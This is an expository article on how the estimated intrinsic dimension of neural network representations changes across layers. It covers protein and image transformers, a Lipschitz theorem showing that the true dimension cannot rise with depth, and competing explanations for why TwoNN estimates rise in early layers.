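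$$\langle L\rangle = L_0+\sigma^2\sum_\mu\lVert h^\mu\rVert^2$$

The noise thus acts as a penalty on large activations. The part of each representation that the output weights map to zero adds to this penalty without lowering the error, so training shrinks it to zero. This removes directions that don't matter for the task, even though the task doesn't require a low dimension. When the classes are hard to separate, extra directions can lower the error by more than they add to the penalty, and the network keeps them. Recanatesi and colleagues interpret the early expansion and late reduction in dimension as a balance between lowering the error and limiting the penalty.

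The derivation simplifies a good deal by treating gradient noise as independent for every weight, although real gradient noise is correlated. Its result limits the number of flat directions in the last hidden layer to the number of outputs. This limit is tight for the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, but for ImageNet it is 1,000, which can't account for an estimate as low as 18 in VGG-16's last hidden layer.

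## Measurements across the layers of protein and image-generating transformers

A classifier can name a photograph's category after discarding most of its contents, but ESM-2 and Image GPT need more detail because they have to produce missing pieces of their input. Valeriani and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises early and then falls in both families, as in classifiers, but the lowest estimates come in the middle of the network. In all but the smallest image model, the dimension then rises again before the output.

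### How the two families work

A protein is a chain of amino acids of about 20 kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. ESM-2 predicts a hidden letter from the letters on both sides by giving each possible amino acid a probability. It was trained on sequences from UniRef50, a large public database.

OpenAI introduced Image GPT in 2020, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. The model works on photographs shrunk to 32, 48 or 64 pixels a side, depending on the size of the network. A preprocessing step replaces each pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 standard colours and lays the pixels out in a single line, row by row. Going along this line, the network gives each of the 512 colours a probability of coming next. Training lowers the sum

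$$L=-\sum_i \ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the colour code of pixel $i$. A pixel whose true colour had a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one whose true colour had a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. To generate a picture, a program draws a colour from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the line and repeats, which takes 1,024 draws for a 32-by-32 image.

### Reducing each protein or image to one point

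Valeriani and colleagues took the token vectors after the first normalization step of each block, which rescales them, and averaged them over all positions. In the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, a protein of 300 amino acids has 300 vectors of 1,280 numbers, which averaging reduces to one vector of the same length. Averaging wasn't strictly necessary for the images, which all have the same number of pixels. But without it, each image would have 524,288 numbers even in the smallest Image GPT, and the group's hardware couldn't compute the distances between 90,000 such vectors.

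Averaging has an odd consequence at the input. Before the first block, a pixel's vector depends only on its colour and its position. The position terms add up to the same total for every image, so the average records only how often each colour occurs. Two photographs with the same colours in different arrangements become the same point. Later blocks mix information between positions, and their averages can reflect the arrangement too. The left end of each profile therefore shows the dimension of a set of colour counts or, for proteins, roughly of amino-acid counts. (Whether such discrete inputs have a true dimension above zero at all is a separate problem.)

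The protein sample was the 25,299 training sequences of ProteinNet, a benchmark for relating sequence to structure. The image sample was 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 categories. Valeriani and colleagues report TwoNN estimates on a random quarter of each sample, because the estimates depended least on sample size between a half and an eighth of the data. These subsamples, about 6,300 proteins and 22,500 images, were large enough to keep the random error below half a unit for every value reported here. TwoNN assumes that density is constant out to each point's second neighbour, and Valeriani and colleagues found that this held, on average, out to the sixth.

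### The protein profile

| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Numbers per token | Peak dimension | Dimension after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 35 million | 12 | 480 | about 20 | plateau of 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 33 | 1,280 | about 25 | plateau of 5 to 7 |
| ESM-2 | 3 billion | 36 | 2,560 | about 32 | plateau of 5 to 7 |
| Image GPT S | 76 million | 24 | 512 | about 25 | no second peak |
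| Image GPT M | 455 million | 36 | 1,024 | about 28 | minimum near 22, then a second peak |
| Image GPT L | 1.4 billion | 48 | 1,536 | about 32 | minimum near 22, then a second peak |

In ESM-2, the peak in estimated intrinsic dimension takes up roughly the first third of the network. The estimate then drops quickly to a plateau that spans more than half of the layers, and climbs back to about its input value near the output. The peak grows with model size, but the plateau hardly changes, even though the largest model represents each token with more than five times as many numbers as the smallest.

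This is the most convincing fall in dimension in either family. The plateau lies well inside the range where TwoNN is accurate, and the estimate at the peak is, if anything, too low. The second neighbour is typically 12% further away than the first when the dimension is 6, and about 2% further when it is 32. A modest distortion of the distances couldn't produce this difference.

Valeriani and colleagues compare the plateau with an earlier measurement made without a neural network. In *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution*, Facco, Pagnani and colleagues (2019) used distances between sequences to estimate how many independent directions evolution can take from a given sequence. They found values between 6 and 12 within single protein families. Valeriani and colleagues call the correspondence remarkable and suggest that the plateau layers capture the variability that evolution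 allows.

The match is loose, because the two ranges overlap only between 6 and 7. ProteinNet also mixes many families, whereas each 2019 value describes a single family. The comparison could still be fair if a protein's nearest neighbours in the plateau layers are mostly its relatives, since TwoNN uses only each protein's two nearest neighbours. But in a thinned sample of 6,300 varied proteins, many will have few close relatives left. The safest conclusion is that both ranges are small compared with the length of a protein.

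Protein representations are also simple in that much of their variance lies along one direction. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that one principal component holds 54.3% of the variance of averaged vectors in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, and 67.3% in the open version of ESM3, a successor that also takes protein structure as input. A protein's position along this component closely follows how badly the model predicts its amino acids (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.94). The sample included shuffled and random sequences, which probably increased the variance along this component. But a dominant component doesn't imply a low intrinsic dimension, because the remaining variance can be spread over many directions.

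### The image profile

The estimated intrinsic dimension peaks early in all three Image GPT models. In the two larger ones, it then falls to a minimum near 22 at a relative depth of about 0.4, climbs gradually to a second, less pronounced peak, and ends close to its value at the input. In the small model, it rises and falls only once, much as it does in a convolutional classifier.

The image peaks also grow with model size, but the models differ in image resolution as well as number of parameters. The large Image GPT works on images of 4,096 pixels and the small one on images of 1,024. More detailed images could vary in more ways in the early layers regardless of network size.

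The image results need more caution than the protein ones because the peaks and minima all lie above 20, where estimates are best treated as lower bounds. With a minimum of 22 and a peak of 32, the second neighbour is typically 3.2% and 2.2% further away than the first, respectively. Random error can't explain the difference between the minimum and the peak, but a bias that varies between layers might explain part of it. Doimo repeated the measurement on all 90,000 images with Gride, using the second and fourth neighbours. The double peak appeared again in the large model, with a minimum of 24.2 and a second peak of 28, so it doesn't depend on the thinned sample or on TwoNN.

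Valeriani and colleagues also point out that 22 falls within the range of 13 to 24 that Ansuini and colleagues measured near the output of ImageNet classifiers. Doimo found about 20 at the output of ResNet152 on the same 90,000 photographs he used for Image GPT. Networks trained in different ways may arrive at a similar description of the same images, but agreement to within a few units isn't strong evidence of this, because Image GPT works on tiny versions of the photographs and its minimum shifts by two units when only the estimator changes.

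### Where the profiles depart from those of classifiers

The estimated intrinsic dimension rises early in all of these networks, but its later course differs. In the convolutional classifiers, it is lowest at or near the output. In ESM-2, it is lowest over a long stretch of middle layers and then rises again. In the larger Image GPT models, its lowest point after the first peak comes before or near the halfway point of the network.

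The transformer peaks, at 20 to 32, are also much lower than the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in classifiers. Valeriani and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the transformer representations have fewer coordinates. Image GPT S has 512 after averaging, while a convolutional layer has between tens of thousands and about a million. The averaging probably lowers the estimate as well. Each point cloud in the classifier measurements also contained only one image category, so there is no reason to expect the peak heights to agree.

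The late rise in ESM-2 and Image GPT is more likely to come from what the last layers must produce than from training without labels. The head measurements of Basile and colleagues already gave some reason to doubt that the absence of labels causes it, and *Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) adds profiles of the representations themselves for DINOv2 and CLIP. In both, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, as in classifiers. DINOv2 learns from images alone, but its training doesn't require it to output pixels.

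### How quickly neighbours change

Layer-to-layer overlap follows the dimension closely in ESM-2. It stays around 0.5 over the first 40% of the layers, so each block replaces about half of a protein's nearest neighbours. It exceeds 0.9 on the plateau of the two larger models. It drops again in the last layers, where the dimension rises.

Image GPT shows a weaker version of the same pattern. The overlap is about 0.7 up to a relative depth of 0.4, then rises more gradually to about 0.9 and drops again near the output. Valeriani and colleagues contrast this with convolutional classifiers, in which neighbours change substantially only in the very last layers, where the network sorts images into categories.

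Overlap is lower in the shallower models, as expected even if they rearrange neighbours no more in total than the deeper ones. If a 36-block network keeps 90% of neighbours at each block and the lost ones don't return, it keeps $0.9^3$, or about 73%, over three blocks. A 12-block network with the same total rearrangement would therefore have an overlap of about 0.73 per block.

*Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) repeats the TwoNN and overlap measurements on protein models and also finds that successive layers on the plateau have similar neighbourhoods. It concludes that each layer builds on the existing representation instead of reorganizing it. The architecture makes this easier, because a block that adds only a small result to the running total leaves the neighbours almost unchanged. But the early blocks of ESM-2 have the same design and still replace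 half of the neighbours, so the network must have learned the stability of the plateau.

### The order in which the profile forms

The parts of the profile appear at different times during training. Valeriani and colleagues had copies of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 from the start of training and from steps 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 500,000. By step 10,000 the early peak had appeared, but the rest of the curve still looked like that of the untrained network. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the dimension of the middle layers fell substantially and that of the last layers began to rise toward its value at the input. After that, the peak grew slightly and the plateau sank a little further.

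The large Image GPT started training with a flat intrinsic dimension profile. Its first peak formed within 130,000 steps, and the second formed later in the million-step run. Doimo reports that from step 260,000 to the end of training, the estimate at the minimum, just after block 23 of 48, fell from 25 to 24.2. Over the same period, the estimate at block 41 rose from 24.3 to 28, reaching 26.3 by step 520,000.

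So the minimum in the middle of Image GPT comes mostly from a rise in later layers. At step 260,000, the estimate at block 41 was still slightly lower than in the middle of the network. Over the remaining three quarters of training, the estimate fell by 0.8 in the middle and rose by 3.7 at block 41. In ESM-2, by contrast, the estimate in the middle layers fell a long way. Calling both a compression phase hides this difference, and a theory of why the dimension falls in ESM-2 may do little to explain the dip in Image GPT.

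Doimo hypothesizes that Image GPT first learns the abstractions it needs for generating images and later learns to refine their details, which would explain the late second peak. He says he has no neat interpretation of the double peak or its two-stage formation.

### The encoder-decoder interpretation

An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that code. Valeriani and colleagues propose that large transformers behave like sophisticated autoencoders. The early layers expand the data into many dimensions, the next layers compress them into an abstract, low-dimensional representation, and the last layers decode this representation into amino acids or pixels.

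OpenAI's *Image GPT*, which introduced the model, proposes a similar idea. It reports that features become sharply more useful for classification with depth, then mildly less so, and proposes that the network works in two phases. In the first, each position gathers information from its surroundings. In the second, the network uses the result to predict the next pixels, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI demonstrates that language models can learn to classify and generate images*.

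The intrinsic dimension returns to about its input value at the last layer, and each data point's nearest neighbours change most in the early and final layers. In the large Image GPT, the second peak in dimension roughly mirrors the first. The overlap between neighbours and category labels is highest in the low-dimensional layers.

The last layers decode a separate vector for every position, not the low-dimensional averages used in these measurements. The averages can have an intrinsic dimension of six while the separate vectors still record which amino acid is at each position, as they must for the model to reconstruct the sequence. An autoencoder's narrow layer forces all information through a few numbers, but ESM-2 and Image GPT have no such layer. In each model, every block has the same width and adds its output to its input, so details can pass directly from the first layer to the last.

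For a related reason, the return to the input dimension doesn't show that the last layers undo the work of the early layers. At the input, the averages reflect little more than the counts of colours or amino acids. Near the output, each position's vector has to identify a colour or an amino acid, so the average should again mostly reflect counts. The dimensions at the input and near the output could therefore be similar whatever happens in between. The return does suggest that the last layers go back to the level of individual tokens.

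The interpretation also predicts little about how the dimension changes in the final layers. In ESM-2 the dimension rises up to the output, while in Image GPT it falls after the second peak. Valeriani and colleagues attribute the difference to factors such as pixel brightness, image preprocessing and the training task, and say that the compressed layers can have a higher or lower dimension than the ends of the network. The small Image GPT has no second peak, though it also predicts pixels. In preliminary tests on language, GPT-2 XL also had no second peak like Image GPT's, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 (2023) had three peaks.

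Experiments that remove layers test the idea more directly than geometric measurements do. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 models from seven protein families, including ESM-2 and ESM3. They skipped one layer at a subset of positions and measured how much the representations at other positions changed in later layers. In ESM-2, skipping an early layer usually changed these representations much more than skipping a late one, and the difference grew with model size. In the 15-billion-parameter model, skipping any one of many layers in the second half had little effect on later computation. Similarity between layers was also high across the same layers, which agrees with the stable neighbours on the plateau.

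They also trained a separate readout for each layer to see which amino acid the network would predict if it stopped there. In the larger ESM-2 models, agreement with the final prediction improved most in the last few layers, where the dimension rises. Across the seven families, however, the top prediction was often settled well before the last layer, and later layers mainly adjusted the probabilities. This fits a long stretch of little change followed by a short final readout better than it fits a decoder that mirrors the encoder.

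ESM3 doesn't follow the usual pattern. Its early layers have the weakest effects, and predictions of how mutations affect a protein hardly improve over the first 60% of the network. Over the same stretch, the representations ESM3 computes from a protein's sequence and from its structure are very similar, so Siji and colleagues suggest that these layers mostly align the two kinds of input. They measured similarity and the effects of skipping layers, not dimension, but their results make it risky to assume that ESM3 has its plateau where ESM-2 does.

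### Checks on the method

Valeriani and colleagues tested the effect of averaging over image positions on a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional classifier, using CIFAR-10. Averaging lowered the dimension estimates, most of all in the early layers, but the dimension still rose and then fell across the layers. They think the drop was largest in the early layers because those have only 16 channels, and averaging over positions leaves one number per channel. Transformers have at least 480 numbers per token throughout, so the distortion should be smaller.

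That argument is reasonable for the number of coordinates, but it doesn't cover the loss of order, which matters more for a protein sequence than for a classifier's final feature map. The test also involved neither proteins nor a transformer. Averaging does keep useful information. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, other ways of compressing a protein's vectors made predictions of protein properties less accurate on average. However, averaged vectors can be good for prediction and still have a different intrinsic dimension from the original vectors.

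In the large Image GPT, taking the vectors after self-attention or after the MLP gave nearly the same dimension profile as taking them after the first normalization step. The overlap curves kept the same shape as the neighbourhood size varied from 1 to 50 points.

Valeriani and colleagues found that the peak, plateau and final rise seen in ESM-2 also appear in the protein models ESM-1b, ESM-1v, ProtBert and ProtT5-XL-U50, whose training data came from three versions of the UniRef database. These models differ in architecture and size, which makes the three-part shape one of the better replicated results in this area.

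### A 2026 model of gene expression

Image GPT dates from 2020, and no one appears to have published a layer-by-layer dimension profile of an image generator from 2025 or 2026. Biology has a newer example in EVA-RNA, a 32-layer transformer that the French company Scienta describes in a preprint, *EVA* (2026). It learns to fill in hidden measurements of gene activity in tissue samples. Each token represents one gene and its measured activity.

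The Scienta team ran TwoNN on EVA-RNA's representations of up to 50,000 individual gene tokens from 100 samples, without averaging over positions. Early in training, the estimated dimension increased across the network. After about step 100,000 it decreased, and by step 500,000 it had dropped to around 1 in the last layer, while the early layers stayed high-dimensional. ESM-2's dimension also increased before it decreased, but it rose at the output, whereas EVA-RNA's collapsed.

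The models' different outputs are a plausible explanation. For each hidden value, EVA-RNA computes a mean, a spread and a probability of zero from the token's final vector. Each of these three numbers depends on a single direction in that vector, so variation in any other direction doesn't affect the prediction. ESM-2 assigns probabilities to about 20 amino acids, which can use up to 19 independent directions. Both models fill in hidden parts of their input, so that task alone doesn't determine whether the dimension rises or falls at the end.

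The change over time is harder to interpret because the training task also changed. Over 500,000 steps, the share of hidden values decreased from 95% to 15%, and the maximum number of genes per input tripled during the first 400,000. The fall after step 100,000 may be due as much to predictions becoming easier with more context as to longer training.

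## Why the estimate rises although the true dimension cannot

In nearly all the networks described so far, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension can't rise there, whatever the weights are. Their proof requires only a limit on how much a layer stretches distances.

### The theorem

A layer $f$ is Lipschitz if it never moves two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they were, for some fixed number $L$:

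$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The number can be enormous as long as it is finite. Take a point $x$ and draw a ball of radius $r/L$ around it. The layer moves every point in this ball to within $r$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $r$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as large a share of the data as the first ball did. If $P$ is the share before the layer and $Q$ the share after it,

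$$Q(f(x),r)\ge P(x,r/L)$$

The pointwise dimension compares the logarithm of this share with the logarithm of the radius. For small $r$, $\ln r$ is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\ln Q(f(x),r)}{\ln r}\le\frac{\ln P(x,r/L)}{\ln(r/L)}\left(1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln r}\right)$$

As $r$ shrinks to zero, the fraction on the right approaches the dimension at $x$ and the bracket approaches 1, so the dimension at $f(x)$ can't exceed the dimension at $x$. The same holds for each layer, so the true dimension can't rise with depth.

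The result depends heavily on taking the limit. Suppose that $P(x,r)=r^2$, as on a sheet, and that $L=1000$. The right-hand side is then 4 at $r=10^{-3}$, 2.6 at $r=10^{-10}$, and 2.06 at $r=10^{-100}$. So the theorem constrains the dimension in the limit of infinitely small distances, but it constrains measurements at the distances between actual photographs much less.

A Lipschitz map also cannot raise the Hausdorff dimension, a related definition that describes a whole set rather than a single point. This result has long been standard in fractal geometry. Schulte and Rügamer prove the pointwise version and apply both to neural networks. They also note that a Lipschitz layer leaves the dimension unchanged if its inverse is Lipschitz too. A layer can therefore lower the true dimension only if it merges points or shrinks the distances between some of them by arbitrarily large factors.

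Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) had already remarked, in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, that the dimension can't increase from layer to layer because each layer is a function of the previous activations alone. That reason isn't quite enough, because some continuous functions raise the dimension. The Hilbert curve, for example, maps a line segment onto a full square, raising the dimension from one to two. It isn't Lipschitz, because the distance between two points in the square can be as large as a constant times the square root of their distance on the segment, which for close points is far larger than the distance itself. According to the appendix to Schulte and Rügamer's paper, if the new distances are at most a constant times the original distance to the power $\alpha$, the dimension can grow by a factor of at most $1/\alpha$.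 The Hilbert curve has $\alpha=1/2$ and reaches this limit.

### Which layers meet the condition

Multiplying by weights, convolving, setting negative activations to zero, pooling and adding a block's input to its output are all Lipschitz operations. So are the usual smooth activation functions and softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Normalization layers divide by the spread of the activations, which could be close to zero. In practice they add a small constant to the divisor, which limits how much they can stretch distances.

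Self-attention scores pairs of tokens by multiplying their vectors together, so doubling the vectors quadruples the scores. Because the stretching increases with the size of the vectors, no single $L$ works for all possible inputs, but a finite $L$ exists on any bounded set of inputs. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, and continuous layers turn bounded sets of this kind into bounded sets, so every attention layer in an image transformer meets the condition on the inputs it receives.

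Operations that jump don't meet this condition. Schulte and Rügamer list rounding to fixed levels, choosing the largest of several values, and top-$k$ gating, in which a network sends each input to only a few of its parts. The proof still works at every input that isn't exactly on the boundary where the jump happens, because it uses only small balls around a point. Random noise is a more serious exception because it can add directions, but the measurements use trained networks that compute the same output every time.

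Differences in dimension between categories that a layer mixes do not explain the rise either. The theorem applies to each category separately, and when Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of several individual ImageNet categories in a ResNet-34, those estimates also rose.

### What the contradiction implies

If the estimate rises from 40 to 100 between two layers while the true dimension stays the same or falls, the estimator's error must have changed by at least 60. The profile therefore can't be defended in the usual way, by saying that the estimator may be wrong by a lot but is wrong in the same way at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer go further and conclude that the estimated patterns are not at all indicative of the true dimension. The proof doesn't quite establish that, because an estimator that puts some layers in the wrong order can still put others in the right order. The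 fall in the estimate could be real, since the theorem allows the true dimension to fall, but the theorem is equally consistent with a true dimension that never changes.

Brown and colleagues drew a milder conclusion from the same contradiction. They attributed the rise to errors in TwoNN but kept the estimate as a measure of how complex a representation is, and used it to study how regularization affects classifiers. They argue that a layer can change the distances between neighbours, and so the estimate, without changing the true dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) similarly treats the curves of convolutional networks as evidence about both the geometry of representations and the estimator's sensitivity to calibration.

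This position is only reasonable if the estimate measures something definite when it doesn't measure the true dimension.

### A strip that looks like a line

If a thousand points lie at random on a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.0005 away along the strip, which is five times the strip's width. Sideways differences therefore hardly affect the distances, and TwoNN returns about 1.1. If a layer then multiplies the sideways coordinate by 10,000, the strip becomes a square, the nearest neighbour is typically 0.016 away in any direction, and TwoNN returns about 2.

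The true dimension is 2 both before and after the layer. The layer can't change it, because the layer is Lipschitz with $L=10{,}000$ and has a Lipschitz inverse. With enough points, the estimate for the strip would also rise to 2, but it would take about 250,000 points for the typical nearest neighbour to be within a tenth of the strip's width.

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise by the relative sizes of the data's coordinates. If one coordinate is much larger than the rest, the data look one-dimensional. When a network shrinks this coordinate, the others become visible and the estimated dimension increases, although the true dimension doesn't.

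On this view the estimate counts the directions in which the data vary by more than the distance between neighbours. This count is well defined and arguably more useful than the true dimension. Camera noise affects every pixel separately, so if pixel values were continuous, the true dimension of a set of photographs could be as high as the number of pixel values in each one. In VGG-16, the true dimension could fall from as much as 150,528 at the input to at most 4,096 in the last hidden layer, while the number of directions with substantial variation rose from 40 to 100 and then fell to 18.

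Schulte and Rügamer suggest that better estimators should, at a minimum, give estimates that never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. But an estimator that met this requirement would have to return 2 for the strip, and therefore also for a line blurred by a little measurement noise. Ignoring such noise is one of the main reasons for choosing the scale of an estimate carefully.

### A thread wound into a ball

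The estimate can also rise when no hidden direction is uncovered. Suppose a thread 100 metres long, thin enough to count as a line, has a thousand points marked on it at random. The estimate is 1 when the thread is straight and about 3 when it is wound into a ball 10 centimetres across. It rises because a point's nearest neighbour in the ball is almost always on another strand, typically less than half a centimetre away, while the nearest point along the thread is typically 5 centimetres away. Winding the thread never moves two points further apart, so it is a Lipschitz function with $L=1$, and the true dimension stays at 1.

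If the early layers of a network act as in the strip example, the estimate for the input is too low, and the later, higher estimate is closer to the true dimension. If they wind up the data like the thread, the later estimate is too high, and it would be wrong to treat high estimates as lower bounds, as most users of TwoNN do.

More data could in principle distinguish the strip from the ball of wound-up thread, because a dense enough sample raises the estimate for the strip and lowers it for the ball. Doimo's check on ResNet152 hints at the strip, because the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew. For the ball, the estimates would rise as the neighbourhoods grew, provided the nearest neighbours were close enough to lie on the same strand. But the photographs may still be too far apart for this, and edge effects in high dimensions could also explain the fall.

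### Adding brightness to handwritten digits

Ansuini and colleagues tested the idea of a dominating direction directly. Their small network for MNIST had shown no early rise, which made it a good place to try to produce one. They changed each digit image $x$ by adding the same random amount of brightness to all of its pixels:

$$x^\star=x+\lambda\,\xi\,(1,1,\dots,1)$$

where $\xi$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each image, and $\lambda=100$. The change stretches the whole cloud of images along one straight line.

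If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, two digits of 784 pixels each can be at most 28 units apart, while the added brightness can separate them by up to 2,800. With this stretching, the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. The true dimension can't have fallen, and probably rose by one, because the added brightness varies independently of the digits.

A network trained on the altered digits still classified about 98% of test images correctly, and its profile now rose and then fell. A convolutional layer can remove this kind of brightness very easily. A filter with weights $w_i$ that add up to zero gives the same result for a patch of the image whether or not a constant $c$ is added to every pixel:

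$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+c)=\sum_i w_i x_i+c\sum_i w_i=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

Once the filters remove the long direction, the other directions again determine which images are neighbours, and the estimate can return to roughly its original value.

Ansuini and colleagues think that the early layers remove brightness and contrast from photographs in the same way. This would explain why the estimate is low for the raw images and then rises. It also fits the flat profile of the untrained VGG-16, since the weights in a random filter don't generally add up to zero, so the filter passes the brightness on.

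The experiment is the best causal evidence on the rise because it changed only one feature of the data. It shows that a dominating nuisance direction is enough to produce a rise in a small network. It is still unclear whether such a direction produces the rise in networks for photographs, because the added brightness was far stronger than anything in ordinary pictures. A more informative experiment would even out the brightness and contrast of ImageNet photographs and measure how much of the rise disappears.

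### A synthetic task with no dominating direction

If early rises come from directions like brightness, data without such directions shouldn't produce them. Cagnetta and colleagues give an example with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial classification task that imitates how pictures are made of parts. Each class can generate any of $m$ different groups of $s$ high-level features. Each of these features can generate any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for a fixed number of levels. The groups that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and exchanging one for another never changes the class.

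With three levels, $s=2$ and $m=3$, every input is a string of 8 symbols, and each class has $3^7=2{,}187$ possible strings. A network can solve the task by repeatedly replacing each pair of symbols with the single feature it stands for, which shortens the description from 8 symbols to 4, then 2, then 1. Cagnetta and colleagues found that trained convolutional networks do something like this. After enough training, the second layer barely responded to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms, and each further layer was insensitive to exchanges of synonyms one level higher.

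They estimated the dimension from the way neighbours get closer as the sample grows. In $d$ dimensions, the typical distance $\delta$ to the nearest of $N$ points shrinks as

$$\delta\propto N^{-1/d}$$

so ten times as many points reduce the distance by a factor of 3.2 in two dimensions but only 1.26 in ten. In a trained network the resulting dimension fell at every layer, with no rise at the start. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute this to the absence of spurious or noisy directions in the data.

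The result agrees with the strip account but supports it only weakly. It comes from one network trained on one instance of the task, with an estimator other than TwoNN. The networks in the study also combine neighbouring symbols at each layer, in a way that suits a steady reduction in dimension. Nobody ran the obvious control of adding a large irrelevant coordinate to the strings to see whether the estimate would rise, as it did for the digits.

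### Brightness in the rat's visual cortex and in VGG-16

The visual cortex also processes images in stages and discards information about brightness. In *Prune and distill* (2022), Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues asked whether the estimated dimension rises there too. They used recordings from anaesthetised rats that had been shown 10 objects in 38 views each, which gives 380 points per brain area. The coordinates of each point are the average responses of the recorded neurons, which number between 131 and 260 depending on the area.

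The TwoNN estimate was lowest in the primary visual cortex, V1, rose in the next area, LM, peaked in the third, LI, and fell in the fourth, LL. This order was the same regardless of how many neurons were used. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that single neurons carry less and less information about brightness and contrast along this path. Muratore and colleagues take the two findings together as strong support for the pruning hypothesis.

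That claim seems too strong. The two trends occur together, but no one manipulated the brightness information to see whether the dimension would change. The only evidence for the later fall is one small drop between two areas, and the recordings leave out the earliest and last stages of vision. The theorem also doesn't apply to the cortex because, unlike in a network, neurons are noisy and each area receives signals from several others. A rise in the true dimension there would therefore not contradict the theorem.

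Muratore and colleagues' measurements in VGG-16 bear more directly on image classifiers. They sampled 250 units in each layer, showed the network 1,500 ImageNet photographs and calculated how much information each unit's activation carries about the part of the image it responds to. Training greatly reduced the information about brightness in the first layer. The weights of each trained filter there add up to nearly zero, as the calculation above requires, while the small random filters of an untrained network often have weights mostly of one sign.

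Information about contrast, however, increased up to the third convolutional layer and then fell, while information about the direction of edges peaked in the fifth. In networks with trained weights in the early layers and random weights in the later ones, contrast information kept increasing through the random convolutional layers, so the later layers learn to remove it during training.

This timing complicates the simplest version of the pruning hypothesis. The estimated dimension peaks at roughly the third to sixth layer of a 16-layer VGG, so the loss of brightness in the first layer can't account for the whole rise. Removing contrast could account for some of the rest, since it begins at about the right depth. The estimate could also rise because the network computes new features, such as edges and corners, that vary independently of each other.

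Another gap between these measurements and the strip is that they concern how much about brightness can be read from single units, whereas TwoNN depends on how far brightness moves the whole representation. A layer can spread information about brightness over so many units that no single unit carries much of it. Measuring how much of the distance between neighbouring images at each layer comes from brightness would close this gap.

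### Distances between neighbours

Schulte and Rügamer try to explain the rise by examining the distances that the estimators use. They test mainly on three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, but also on image networks. In the language models, the distances to both near and far neighbours grow with depth. In the early layers they grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and so raises the estimate. In later layers the distances to far neighbours grow slightly faster, and the estimate falls a little.

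Schulte and Rügamer rule out two possible reasons for the growing distances. The number of coordinates can't be the cause because it is 4,096 in every layer of these models, and the average angle between representations hardly changes with depth. But the length of the representations grows along with the distances. They think it very likely that this growth increases the distances, which in turn raises the estimates.

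Expansion alone can't raise the estimate, because TwoNN is insensitive to uniform scaling. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.1. From this single ratio $m$, the formula $\ln 2/\ln m$ gives a dimension of 7.3, and doubling both distances changes nothing. Adding 1 to both gives 2.0 and 2.1, and the estimate rises to 14.2. The estimate therefore rises when near and far neighbours move away by the same amount rather than by the same factor.

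New variation in unrelated directions has nearly this effect because, by Pythagoras's theorem, it adds about the same amount to every squared distance. If that amount is 3, squared distances of 1 and 1.21 become 4 and 4.21, the ratio of the distances falls from 1.1 to 1.026, and the estimate rises to 27. A Lipschitz layer can't do this to points that are arbitrarily close together, because it must give them nearly the same new variation. It can easily do it to the photographs or prompts in a sample, which are much further apart.

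The account in terms of distances is correct, but it restates how the estimators work instead of explaining why the ratios change. Growing length isn't the general cause, because in convolutional networks the estimates rise in the early layers even though representations tend to get shorter with depth. Schulte and Rügamer report this shortening and point out that these networks also have fewer activations in later layers, which makes shorter representations unsurprising.

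### The spread of variance across directions

Schulte and Rügamer's second proposal is that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. They measure this with the von Neumann entropy. Principal component analysis gives the variance along each component, and dividing by the total gives shares $p_1,p_2,\dots$ that add up to 1. The entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

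The entropy $S$ is zero when a single direction holds all the variance and $\ln n$ when $n$ directions share it equally, so $e^S$ can serve as an effective number of directions. Like the TwoNN estimate, it doesn't change when every activation doubles.

The entropy curves closely resemble the curves of estimated dimension across the layers of the language models, four convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Two of the vision transformers belong to DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINOv2, so the resemblance also holds in recent models. Unlike the true dimension, entropy can rise from layer to layer without contradicting any theorem.

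For the strip, the thread and the brightened digits, entropy and TwoNN also move together:

| Cloud of points | True dimension | TwoNN, 1,000 points | Effective directions, $e^S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin strip | 2 | about 1.1 | 1 |
| Strip widened to a square | 2 | about 2 | 2 |
| Straight thread | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Thread wound into a ball | 1 | about 3 | 3 |
| Sheet rolled into a loose spiral | 2 | about 2 | up to 3 |

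If the original pixel values in the digit experiment run from 0 to 1, the added brightness would account for more than 99.9% of the variance. The entropy would then stay near zero until a layer removes the brightness. The entropy account and the strip account therefore describe the same change. The entropy and the dimension estimate are both low while one direction dominates, and both rise when a layer reduces the variance along that direction.

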